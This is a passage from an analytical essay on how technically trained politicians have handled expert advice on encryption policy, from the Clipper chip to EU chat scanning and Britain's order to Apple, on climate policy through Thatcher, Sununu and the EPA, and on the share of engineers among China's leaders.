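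StateScoop (2026) reported that a subcommittee split along party lines at a hearing on 3 June. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in chambers that Democrats control.

### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices have the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them, even under a court order. Lawful access means a built-in way for police to read encrypted messages, usually with a warrant.

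The first big attempt to provide it was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton White House announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking agency, designed the chip for telephones. It worked like this:

1. Two phones agreed on a new key for each call, and the chips used it to scramble the speech.
2. Every chip also had a permanent key of its own. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the call's key, locked with that permanent key.
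3. Two government offices each held half of every permanent key.
4. Police with a warrant could collect both halves, unlock the block, recover the call's key and listen.

Splitting the key was meant to prevent abuse, since no single office could listen alone. Civil liberties groups objected that the plan gave the government too much power. *Computer Science and the Law*, an essay in Communications of the ACM by a computer scientist who took part in the dispute, reports a separate objection from technologists, that a complicated cryptographic system is risky to deploy anywhere.

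In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that callers could defeat the wiretap access built into the government's Clipper chip. The chip sent a block of data with each call that let police recover the encryption key. The receiving chip was supposed to reject fake blocks by checking each one against a 16-bit checksum, a short number that reveals tampering. Because a 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, a computer producing random blocks would find one that passed after about 65,000 tries on average, which took about 42 minutes on the hardware Blaze tested. A caller could then use the government's strong cipher while the police received a useless block.

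The flaw was in the part that gave the police access, not in the cipher. Outside researchers who studied the cipher after the government published it in 1998 found no practical way to break it.

The commercial objections were simpler. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that American officials could listen in on. Companies disliked having to build in a secret design they could not inspect, and AT&T's device with the chip cost more than $1,000. The government did not make the chip compulsory, and few people bought it.

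Some of the best cryptographers in the country designed Clipper, and elected officials, mostly lawyers, approved it. During these years, Schneier visited Ed Markey, who urged the cryptographers to compromise.

### The 1996 report and the export rules

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. A panel of 16 wrote the resulting 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired the panel. Its members included Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography; Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general; Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA; and Willis Ware.

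The panel concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harm to policing and intelligence. It advised the government not to push systems with stored keys on the public before trying them itself, and to loosen export controls gradually without abolishing them. Most members had clearance to see secret evidence, but the panel said the public could debate the question without it. Their agreement matters more than an open letter would, since some members had spent their careers in law enforcement and intelligence.

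The government also controlled encryption through export rules. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies that wanted to sell software abroad usually had to limit its keys to 40 bits. That allows about a trillion possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using idle time on ordinary computers.

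Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption off the weapons list in late 1996, and in January 2000 his administration lifted most of the remaining limits. By then more than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to do the same. Few of them knew any cryptography, but software companies had told them they were losing customers to foreign rivals.

The export rules of the 1990s were aimed at foreigners, but they left ordinary users exposed long after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still contained the weak export versions of encryption and that attackers could trick them into using those versions. The flaws are known as FREAK and Logjam.

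### Keys Under Doormats

The dispute returned in 2014, when Apple and Google began to encrypt phones so that the companies could not unlock them for the police. James Comey, the FBI's director and a lawyer, warned that investigators were "going dark". In July 2015, fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, several of whom had written a similar paper in 1997, replied in *Keys Under Doormats*. The paper made three main technical arguments.

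Modern systems often use a fresh key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so that someone who later breaks into a computer cannot read old messages. Keeping keys for the police would undo that protection. Building in access for the police also makes systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws, as Blaze had found with Clipper. Whoever stored the keys would become a target for criminals and spies. The paper also raised the question of which governments would get access, since a company that obeys an American warrant will receive Chinese or Russian ones too.

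Telephone networks offer some evidence about the last two risks. A 1994 law made American phone companies build a standard way to carry out wiretaps, and many other countries adopted similar systems. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping software in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several US phone companies and copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

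Attackers got into these networks, which are the closest thing to a real test of lawful access. The networks differ from a carefully guarded store of keys, though, and thousands of lawful wiretaps went ahead without a known scandal.

### The case for access

Police and prosecutors have a serious argument against end-to-end encryption. A judge can let officers search a house, open a letter or tap an ordinary phone line, and people have long accepted these intrusions as reasonable for catching criminals. End-to-end encryption removes one such power without a vote in any legislature. Company executives, whom voters cannot dismiss, make the decision instead.

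Child abuse is the hardest case. Companies find most of the abuse images they report by scanning their own services, and they cannot scan messages they cannot read. Incidents reported to the American clearing house for such material fell from about 36 million in 2023 to about 29 million in 2024, soon after Meta began to encrypt Messenger by default. Encryption may not be the only reason. Still, replying only that "the mathematics doesn't allow it" does not address the harm to the children behind those reports.

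Police have other ways to get at encrypted data. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case after paying someone else to break in. In 2020 French and Dutch police infiltrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests. Such operations are expensive and rely on flaws the makers haven't found, so they are better suited to investigating organised crime than to the everyday cases that local police handle.

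In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a way to give governments access to encrypted chats. A messaging company could quietly add an official to a suspect's chat as an extra participant. The company already controls the list of who is in a conversation, so it would not need to weaken the encryption or store any keys. Levy and Robinson compared this to the clips that police once put on telephone wires.

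In 2019, 47 companies, campaign groups and experts signed a letter against what critics called the ghost proposal, which would require an app to hide an extra participant in a conversation. The app's makers would have to build software that misleads their own users, and a hacker or a hostile government could then use it too. Users would also have less reason to trust security updates.

Levy and Robinson knew all of this. Robinson's job was breaking codes, and Levy's was protecting British networks. In 2022 they returned to the subject in a long paper on child safety, saying they saw no reason why scanning on people's own devices could not be safe in many situations.

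Goldman's advice to consider experts' interests is useful here. GCHQ's staff worked for an agency that needs access to communications, while Apple's engineers work for a company that markets its products as private. Academic cryptographers have less at stake financially, but many of them care strongly about privacy. Robert Hannigan, who ran GCHQ until 2017, said publicly a few months after leaving that governments should not weaken end-to-end encryption.

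The two sides of the encryption debate mostly agreed about the mathematics. They disagreed about how likely someone was to misuse access to encrypted data, a factual question with little evidence, and about how much risk to everyone is worth accepting to catch some offenders, a question of values. More technical training would narrow the first disagreement but do little about the second.

### Scanning messages in the European Union

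The European dispute is about scanning. In client-side scanning, software on the user's own phone checks a message or picture before the app encrypts it. Supporters present it as a compromise because it does not require breaking the encryption. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that it is in practice bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest from the privacy site anoni.net.

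In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced companies, including encrypted services, to scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner behind it, had trained as a teacher of mathematics, physics and chemistry. Under a strict definition of technical training, she had more than most of the proposal's critics in the European Parliament.

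The proposal covered three tasks of very different difficulty. Software can find known images by comparing each picture's digital fingerprint with a list. Detecting new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, depends on predictions by software.

A hypothetical example shows why guessing is a problem at this scale. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day and 10,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are illegal. Software that catches 90% of the illegal pictures will find 9,000. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent pictures, it will produce about a million false alarms. Someone will have to look at all the flagged pictures, and fewer than one in 100 will be illegal.

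Scanning for known images is harder to criticize, because fingerprint matching makes far fewer mistakes. According to the anoni.net digest, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, wrote in 2025 that the technology works, is already in use and protects privacy. Security researchers dispute this. In *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), 594 researchers from 34 countries wrote that all the widely used methods, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, are less precise and less secure than their makers claimed. It was their fifth such letter since 2023. The researchers, who needed a doctorate or its equivalent to sign, also supported the Parliament's position that authorities should search only the messages of suspects whom a judge has named.

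A temporary law has meanwhile let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. Patrick Breyer, a lawyer, former Pirate Party member of the Parliament and leading opponent of scanning, wrote in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (2026) that the Parliament had rejected the law twice in March. On 9 July, 314 members voted against it and 276 for it, but it still went through, probably because rejecting the text at this stage required 361 votes, a majority of all members.

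Members of the European Parliament won an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted chats from the EU's message-scanning regime, as Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reported. Member states accepted it two weeks later. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

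The permanent law is still under negotiation. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November records that at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the governments were considering ways to bypass the Parliament's negotiators.

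In June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but that may not last. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that, in the German bar association's reading, a text leaked on 1 December removes the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption. The association warned that companies could then scan on people's devices. The lawyers were making the same argument as the cryptographers a week before the talks were due to end on 8 December.

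### Britain's order to Apple

Britain used an existing power in secret. The Investigatory Powers Act lets the home secretary serve a technical capability notice, which Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes as a secret order that makes a company change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, noted a Washington Post report that the home secretary had served one on Apple that January.

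The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that stores the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's own devices. Apple could not read files protected this way, even with a warrant. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the setting in Britain instead of building a way to read the files.

American officials objected to Britain's demand. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reported that the British government had eventually limited it to British users and that Apple had gone back to the tribunal to challenge the narrower version.

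For almost two years, ministers refused to say whether the British government had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's three judges confirmed on 19 November 2026 that it had, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). They found that Britain's enemies would learn nothing from confirmation that they could not learn elsewhere, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson made a similar point in 2018, writing that the details of any access scheme would probably become public anyway. In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the notice was lawful.

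A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep an ability it had always had, and that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not company boards. The first claim is a fair description of iCloud before the new setting. But the government got its access by removing a protection from every British user who wanted it, including the great majority whom no judge would let the police investigate. Users in other countries kept the setting, so a criminal with a foreign account is unaffected.

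Legal procedure did some good in this case. Engineers could explain what the notice would do to security, but it took judges to make the government admit issuing it.

### Why privacy advice was easier to take

Because Ware's principles were separable, Congress could accept the right to see a record, leave out private companies and reject a supervisor, and still pass a law that resembled the experts' advice. The advice on encryption was harder to adopt in part, because the specialists' main message was that no safe version of what governments wanted existed. Storing half of a key in each of two offices, or putting a scanner on the phone, seems a reasonable compromise to legislators who are used to making them, but cryptographers see each as another place for an attacker to get in.

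Ministers also see the harm from encryption sooner than the harm from weakening it. When police find a locked phone in a murder case, they can tell a minister about the victim and the grieving family that same week. The weakness that lawful access creates may not hurt anyone for 15 years, as with the export rules, and by then few people remember who asked for it. Technical staff who remember earlier proposals could help, since they would recognise how each new one resembles Clipper.

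Despite this, the specialists have had more success blocking restrictions on encryption than winning privacy protections. Few people bought Clipper, the export limits fell, and the EU's temporary law does not cover encrypted chats. On encryption, the specialists had powerful allies in technology companies, which stood to lose customers if governments weakened their products and paid for lobbyists and lawsuits. On privacy, many companies opposed them because Ware's code would have restricted what companies could do with their customers' data.

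## Climate policy

The cryptographers' advice suited the technology companies, but climate scientists' advice to governments threatened some of the world's largest industries. Several of the politicians who had to act on it had trained in science or engineering, yet they reached opposite conclusions, and one of them changed position.

### The early warnings

President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in November 1965, in a report on pollution. They estimated that burning coal, oil and gas would raise the amount in the air by about 25% by 2000, which could cause marked changes in climate. (The actual rise was about 15%.) The section on carbon dioxide, by a panel under the oceanographer Roger Revelle, considered scattering reflective particles over the oceans, at a cost of about $500 million a year, but did not suggest burning less fuel.

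In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by about 3°C, with a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021. *A short history of the successes and failures*, an account of the international climate negotiations, describes the underlying science as essentially settled by the mid-1960s. That is fair for the basic mechanism, but a government might reasonably respond very differently to the two ends of Charney's range.

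James Hansen, a physicist who ran a NASA climate institute, told a Senate committee in June 1988 that he was 99% sure the recent warming was a real trend rather than chance. He also said the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate, a claim some of his colleagues thought premature. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC still allowed that natural variation might explain the warming so far. By 2001 the IPCC thought it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Expert consensus on the cause therefore formed during the 1990s, after politicians had begun to take sides.

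### The chemist who changed her mind

Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister from 1979 to 1990, meets even Cheng Li's strict definition of a technocrat. She studied chemistry at Oxford and did her final-year research on the structure of an antibiotic under Dorothy Hodgkin, a future Nobel laureate. She then worked for about three years as an industrial chemist before becoming a tax barrister. Agar argues in *Thatcher, Scientist* that this experience left her less in awe of science than other ministers were, because she knew how ordinary laboratory work is. As the minister responsible for science in 1971, she accepted a market-style reform of research funding that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, opposed.

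In September 1988 Margaret Thatcher warned the Royal Society about global warming. Her *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)* suggested that people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment" with the planet. She promised research and sustainable development but set no target. An earlier draft had suggested a world levy on fuel prices. Thatcher understood the chemistry, but according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988*, her chancellor, Nigel Lawson, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics, called such ideas "political dynamite" and had the line cut.

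The foundation that keeps her archive thinks her scientific background made her unusually alert to the problem and put her at odds with much of the political right. That is plausible, but people without such a background also helped her. The usual account credits the idea for the speech to Crispin Tickell, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, a history graduate who had written a book on climate and world affairs. The subject was also politically attractive, because she was looking for new issues as economic worries eased, and her government favoured nuclear power over coal, whose miners had fought the government in a year-long strike.

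Thatcher's *Speech at the Second World Climate Conference*, given in Geneva about two weeks before she resigned in November 1990, went much further. She offered to bring Britain's carbon dioxide emissions back to their 1990 level by 2005 if other leading countries joined in, and she called for binding international commitments. She listed what scientists did not yet know, including the role of clouds and where the extra carbon was going. She also pointed out that warming might be faster than the models predicted as well as slower, and compared early action to a premium on fire insurance.

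One passage shows that Thatcher understood the figures. She told the conference that nature releases about 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and people only 26 billion. Nature also absorbs about as much as it releases, which many sceptics leave out, so the human share builds up year after year. She added that concentrations would keep rising if governments did nothing. Britain met her target, largely because power companies switched from coal to gas after her government privatised electricity.

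She had not always been so willing to act on incomplete evidence. When other European countries wanted to cut the pollution that causes acid rain, her government insisted on proof of cause and effect first. An official quoted in *Modelling and the Nation*, a history of British climate prediction, remembered her asking how many salmon closing Drax, the country's largest coal-fired power station, would save. Nerlich (2015) records that less than a year before Geneva, she wanted more science before setting precise targets for greenhouse gases.

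In her 2002 book *Statecraft*, Thatcher turned against climate policy. In a passage reprinted by the free-market blog MasterResource, she called climate change the favourite subject of "doomsters", described the science as "extremely obscure", and wrote that the issue gave them an excuse for worldwide socialism. DeSmog's *Who Was Responsible For Thatcher's Climate Change U-Turn?* (2015) traces her new view to pamphlets from free-market institutes, some of which received funding from oil companies. DeSmog campaigns against climate denial and presents the pamphlets as lobbying. But Richard Lindzen, who wrote one of them, was a distinguished atmospheric physicist at MIT, so checking his credentials would not have warned her off. Goldman's second check, how many other experts agree, would have, because Lindzen belonged to a small minority.

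In 1990 Margaret Thatcher asked for binding commitments on emissions, but in 2002 she described the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding emission limits for rich countries, as anti-growth, anti-capitalist and anti-American. New evidence cannot explain her reversal, since the case that people were warming the planet had grown much stronger in those 12 years. The remedy had become more concrete, though.

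### An engineer in the White House

John Sununu had more technical training than Thatcher. DeSmog's *John H. Sununu* lists his doctorate in mechanical engineering from MIT, and he taught engineering before becoming governor of New Hampshire. In a 1983 speech to mechanical engineers, he complained that technical information often loses quality as it moves up through government, according to Mervis's *Can An Engineer Run Bush's Team?*. In 1989 he became chief of staff to President George H. W. Bush, a job that let him decide much of what reached the president.

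Sununu distrusted climate models, and by several accounts he had a simple one installed on his office computer to try it himself. His doubts had a basis, because the models of the time represented oceans and clouds crudely, as Thatcher acknowledged in Geneva. Both recognised much the same gap in the science, but she took it as a reason to insure against the worst, while he took it as a reason to wait. An engineering doctorate does not settle how much to spend against an uncertain danger, because that is partly a question of values.

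Sununu's main opponent inside the administration was William Reilly, a lawyer and planner who headed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and wanted the United States to lead on climate. In November 1989, ministers from 67 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands to consider freezing carbon dioxide emissions and then cutting them by 20% by 2005. The writer Nathaniel Rich, whose account is summarised in Wikipedia's *John H. Sununu*, holds Sununu responsible for preventing the agreement. Sununu, an engineer, resisted the position of most climate scientists, which Reilly supported.

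Sununu was not the only obstacle. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes the administration's retreat to growing opposition from business. Sununu left the White House in December 1991, and six months later Bush still would not accept binding targets. The treaty that governments agreed to in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 contained no binding limits for individual countries and no way to enforce any, according to ADST's *Negotiating the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2015). Without Sununu, the administration would probably have given Reilly a fairer hearing but still taken a similar position.

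He did not change his mind afterwards. In 2013, a meteorologist who also doubted that people were causing global warming introduced him to an audience, and he promised them "some sound science" on the subject, according to Outside/In's public radio documentary *The Family Business*.

### How engineers in Congress vote

In the current Congress, technically trained members mostly vote with their party. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, has a degree in mechanical engineering. Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, has one in chemical engineering and worked for years at Procter & Gamble. Both sit on the Senate's energy committee.

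In August 2022, Heinrich voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, which put roughly $370 billion into clean energy and other climate measures, and Daines voted against it. In July 2025, Daines voted for President Donald Trump's budget law, which ended or shortened many of the same subsidies, and Heinrich voted against it. Both times, the vice president broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate.

The 2025 law divided technical members less neatly in the House. Bruce Westerman of Arkansas, a Republican engineer and forester who chairs the Natural Resources Committee, voted for it. Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat and physicist, voted against it. So did Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican with two engineering degrees from MIT, but he objected to its effect on the deficit, not to the loss of climate subsidies. Because these laws were huge packages of taxes and spending, the votes show little about what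 each member believes about the climate. Party was a much better guide to how members voted than their degrees were, as Goodwin found for British MPs voting on embryo research.

### Science literacy and polarisation

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and six colleagues tested whether knowing more science makes ordinary people agree about climate change (*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, *Nature Climate Change*, 2012). Many scientists assumed that the public worried too little because it did not understand the evidence. If so, the people who know the most science should worry the most.

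The researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Each person rated the risk that climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity on a scale from 0 to 10. To measure scientific knowledge, the survey included eight basic questions like those in government polls, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Another 14 questions measured numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers and probabilities.

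The survey also used two sets of statements to measure people's outlook. One separated those who accept social hierarchy from those who want more equality. The other separated individualists, who think people should look after themselves, from communitarians, who think society should look after its members. The main comparison was between hierarchical individualists, a group that leans conservative, and egalitarian communitarians.

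Across the whole sample, people who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy worried slightly less. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, worry had a correlation of −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy, so each score explained less than 1% of the differences in worry.

The averages combined opposite patterns in the two groups. Egalitarian communitarians who scored higher on the science and numeracy questions worried somewhat more about the climate, while hierarchical individualists who scored higher worried less. The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers. High scorers in both groups worried less about nuclear power than low scorers did, but the gap between the groups was still wider among high scorers.

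Kahan and his colleagues explained this by noting that one citizen's opinion has no effect on the climate, but a citizen who disagrees with their group can lose friends and standing. People therefore have good reason to believe what their group believes, and better reasoners are better at finding arguments for it.

The pattern has held up fairly well. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 2017 that Americans with more education and science literacy were more divided, by politics or religion, over climate change, stem cells, human evolution and the Big Bang. They found little sign of this for genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which had not become tied to political or religious identity.

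The evidence for the explanation is weaker. A preregistered Swedish study by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not find that more numerate people twist evidence more to suit their politics, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported the same for a large American sample in 2023. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook have offered a simpler account, in which people who reason carefully check a new claim against what they already believe, and partisans start from different beliefs because they trust different sources. Their views can then diverge without anyone defending a group.

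Other critics argued that a general science quiz is a poor measure of climate knowledge. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark found that few Americans could explain how greenhouse gases trap heat, and that reading an explanation of about 400 words made people more likely to accept human-caused warming, whatever their politics. If they are right, a short briefing on climate change may help a legislator more than a science degree earned 30 years earlier.

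Kahan's subjects were also citizens, and his explanation fits office-holders less well. A senator's opinion can affect the climate, but it can also lose the senator an election, a heavier penalty than social disapproval. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican, lost his House primary in 2010 after he said publicly that climate change was real and proposed a carbon tax. The closest evidence about people near power comes from Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook, who in 2015 compared the American public, energy researchers and congressional policy advisers. The advisers accepted human-caused warming more often than the public did, but they were still divided by ideology. The researchers were less divided than either group over whether the planet was warming.

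### The Senate and the Kyoto Protocol

In July 1997, before negotiators finished the Kyoto climate treaty, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The resolution opposed any agreement that bound rich countries but not poor ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Treaties need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so President Bill Clinton never submitted Kyoto for a vote, although his administration signed it. In March 2001 President George W. Bush told four Republican senators that he would not ratify it, as the London Review of Books reported.

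The resolution raised a question of fairness between countries and made a forecast about costs, but it did not dispute the science. On costs, the Senate went against many specialists. More than 2,000 economists had signed a statement that year saying that some policies would slow climate change without lowering American living standards. Robert Solow, who had served on the 1960s automation commission, helped organise the statement. But the economists had in mind a well-designed carbon tax, which the negotiators were not discussing.

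The Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution on climate treaties 95–0 in 1997, so differences in senators' training cannot explain the vote. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment two years earlier, but better advice would hardly have overturned a 95-vote margin.

### The courts and the expert agency

Because Congress passed no general limit on greenhouse gases, regulating them fell to the EPA under the Clean Air Act, most of which dates from 1970 and 1990. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act, and that the EPA had to regulate those from vehicles if it found that they endangered health or welfare. The agency issued this endangerment finding in December 2009. It then limited emissions from vehicles, and later from power plants on the basis of similar findings.

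The Court then narrowed the EPA's authority in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A 2015 rule had set limits for power plants that in practice required the industry to shift generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held 6–3 that Congress had not clearly authorised this, as it must for a decision of such economic and political importance. Johansson (2026) stresses in *GHG Standards Repeal* that the ruling did not bar every limit on power plants' greenhouse gases.

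Both sides on the Court made arguments about expertise. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the EPA had told Congress it needed skills in electricity systems that its rules had not traditionally required. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the Court had put itself in the place of both Congress and the expert agency. The rule never took effect, but power companies met its 2030 target by 2019 anyway, mainly because gas and renewables had become cheap.

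The 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended judges' deference to agencies on unclear laws. A federal appeals court had used that deference when it upheld the endangerment finding in 2012, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Judges who review the finding's repeal must now decide for themselves what the Clean Air Act means.

Trump's EPA, led by the lawyer Lee Zeldin, proposed the repeal in August 2025. It originally argued, among other things, that the science was too uncertain. To support this argument, it relied on a report from a panel that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had formed with five researchers who disagreed with established climate science, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Insufficient to Pause Endangerment Case, Groups Argue* (2025). Wright, like Sununu, has an engineering degree from MIT, and he had run an oilfield services company.

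The National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence that September and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the case for it had since grown stronger. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Wright's panel had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, public records and a fair balance of views.

When the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it no longer relied on scientific doubt. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the EPA now argued that the act covers only pollution with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. The first argument is the most far-reaching because, if the courts accept it, no future administration could use the act to limit greenhouse gases, however strong the science becomes.

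The repeal removed the greenhouse gas limits on vehicles. In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on power plants. Health groups, environmental groups and 24 states have challenged the vehicle repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. On 5 October the court refused to restore the vehicle limits while it hears the case, according to *Venner v. EPA* by Our Children's Trust, which represents 18 young people in the lawsuit. The court has not yet ruled on whether the repeal was lawful.

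A brief on Senator Ted Cruz's website defends the repeal on the ground that Congress, not "Unelected Bureaucrats", should make law. Dahl would have agreed with that principle, but whether greenhouse gases endanger health is a factual question, and Congress had told the agency to answer such questions.

### Party, interest and training

This history can be read as evidence that technical training does not overcome party and economic interest. The Senate votes and Sununu's record fit that reading. President Ronald Reagan, a former actor with an economics degree, provides evidence from the other direction. He backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists had warned about both ozone loss and climate change, but few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and the largest of them, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Far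 more of the economy depended on coal and oil.

Another possibility is that technical training may help only when a leader already wants the outcome. Thatcher's Geneva speech is the best evidence for this, because she handled uncertainty better there than most politicians do. A test would compare her with leaders who wanted action but had no technical training.

Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 under Gordon Brown, who had a doctorate in history. The act set a legally binding target for 2050 and created an expert committee to advise on the steps towards it, but left the final decision to Parliament. Only three MPs voted against it at its last stage in the House of Commons. Germany's chancellor at the time, Angela Merkel, had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and also wanted to cut emissions. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, she decided to close Germany's nuclear plants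 years before its coal plants. Britain has since cut its emissions by a larger share than Germany has, although the two countries started with different industries and fuels.

The first reading therefore fits better, though Thatcher is a partial exception. Her chemistry training seems to have improved her arguments more than it determined which side she took. Brown's government managed without such training by giving experts a permanent advisory role, but that arrangement still depends on politicians' support. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, then the Conservative leader, who has an engineering degree and used to work in software, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Theresa May, a geography graduate who had strengthened the act's target as prime minister, publicly opposed her.

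## China under engineer leaders

Technically trained leaders have always been a minority in Britain and the United States, so their record shows little about how a government full of them would behave. China has had such a government. In 1997 and 2002, every member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, had trained as an engineer. The number of engineers near the top has since fallen and risen again, which allows a rough check of whether Chinese policy changed with it.

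Every five years a party congress chooses the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members plus alternates who attend without a vote. The committee formally elects the Politburo, which has about 25 members, and the Politburo's Standing Committee.

### Cheng Li's count

In *Chinese Technocrats 2.0*, Li (2022) counts China's leaders since 1982 as technocrats only if they had both technical training and a technical career. His definition excludes economists, bankers, and Xi Jinping, who studied chemical engineering at Tsinghua University but did not make a career of it.

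| Party congress | Technocrats among full Central Committee members | Technocrats in the Politburo |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 2% | |
| 1987 | almost 20% | |
| 1997 | more than 50% | |
| 2002 | 44.9% | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| 2007 | 31.3% | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| 2012 | 21.5% | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 2017 | 17.6% | 2 of 25 (8%) |

In 1982 only one government minister was a technocrat: Li Peng, who ran the electric power industry and later became premier. Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader, then spent a decade recruiting engineers. By the turn of the century, technocrats made up 70% of ministers, 74% of provincial party secretaries and 77% of provincial governors.

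Their share then fell under Hu Jintao, a hydraulic engineer. Li attributes this to Hu's allies from the Communist Youth League, who had mostly studied party affairs, economics, law or the humanities. *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022), from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, adds that many officials of that generation grew up during the Cultural Revolution and missed university. Both explanations concern who was available for promotion, not whether the party thought engineers governed badly.

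### Why the 2022 counts differ

The 2022 congress brought technocrats back, but estimates of their number vary considerably. MacroPolo's *Nanometers over GDP* (2023) gives the most detailed count, with 69 technocrats among the 205 full Central Committee members and eight among the 24 Politburo members.

MacroPolo counts people who trained and worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Its definition sounds close to Li's but gives higher numbers for the same people. MacroPolo found 51 technocrats in the 2017 committee, according to South China Morning Post's *Chen Xi*, while Li's 17.6% works out to 36. MacroPolo includes more fields, and the two counts probably also differ in how much technical work they treat as a career.

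The 2017 Politburo shows how much such choices matter. Li counted two technocrats among its 25 members, and MacroPolo counted four. *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, reports that the writer Jonathon Sine put engineers at 20%, or five members.

| Count | Central Committee, 2017 | Central Committee, 2022 | Politburo, 2017 | Politburo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
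| Li | 17.6% | 32.5% (forecast) | 8% | |
| MacroPolo | 25% | 34% | 16% | 33% |
| Sine | | | 20% | 33% |
| Brookings, as reported in the press | 18% | 40% | | |

The 40% figure is the least reliable of these. *The Life of the Party* (Cunningham and Hulkower, 2022) took it from the Wall Street Journal, which credited data from the Brookings Institution, where Li then worked. It covers members with science and technology "backgrounds", a vaguer category than Li's. The 18% beside it appears to be Li's strict figure, rounded, so part of the jump to 40% may come from comparing a strict count with a loose one. About a third is the best estimate, because Li forecast 32.5% from a list of likely members shortly before the congress, and MacroPolo later found a similar share.

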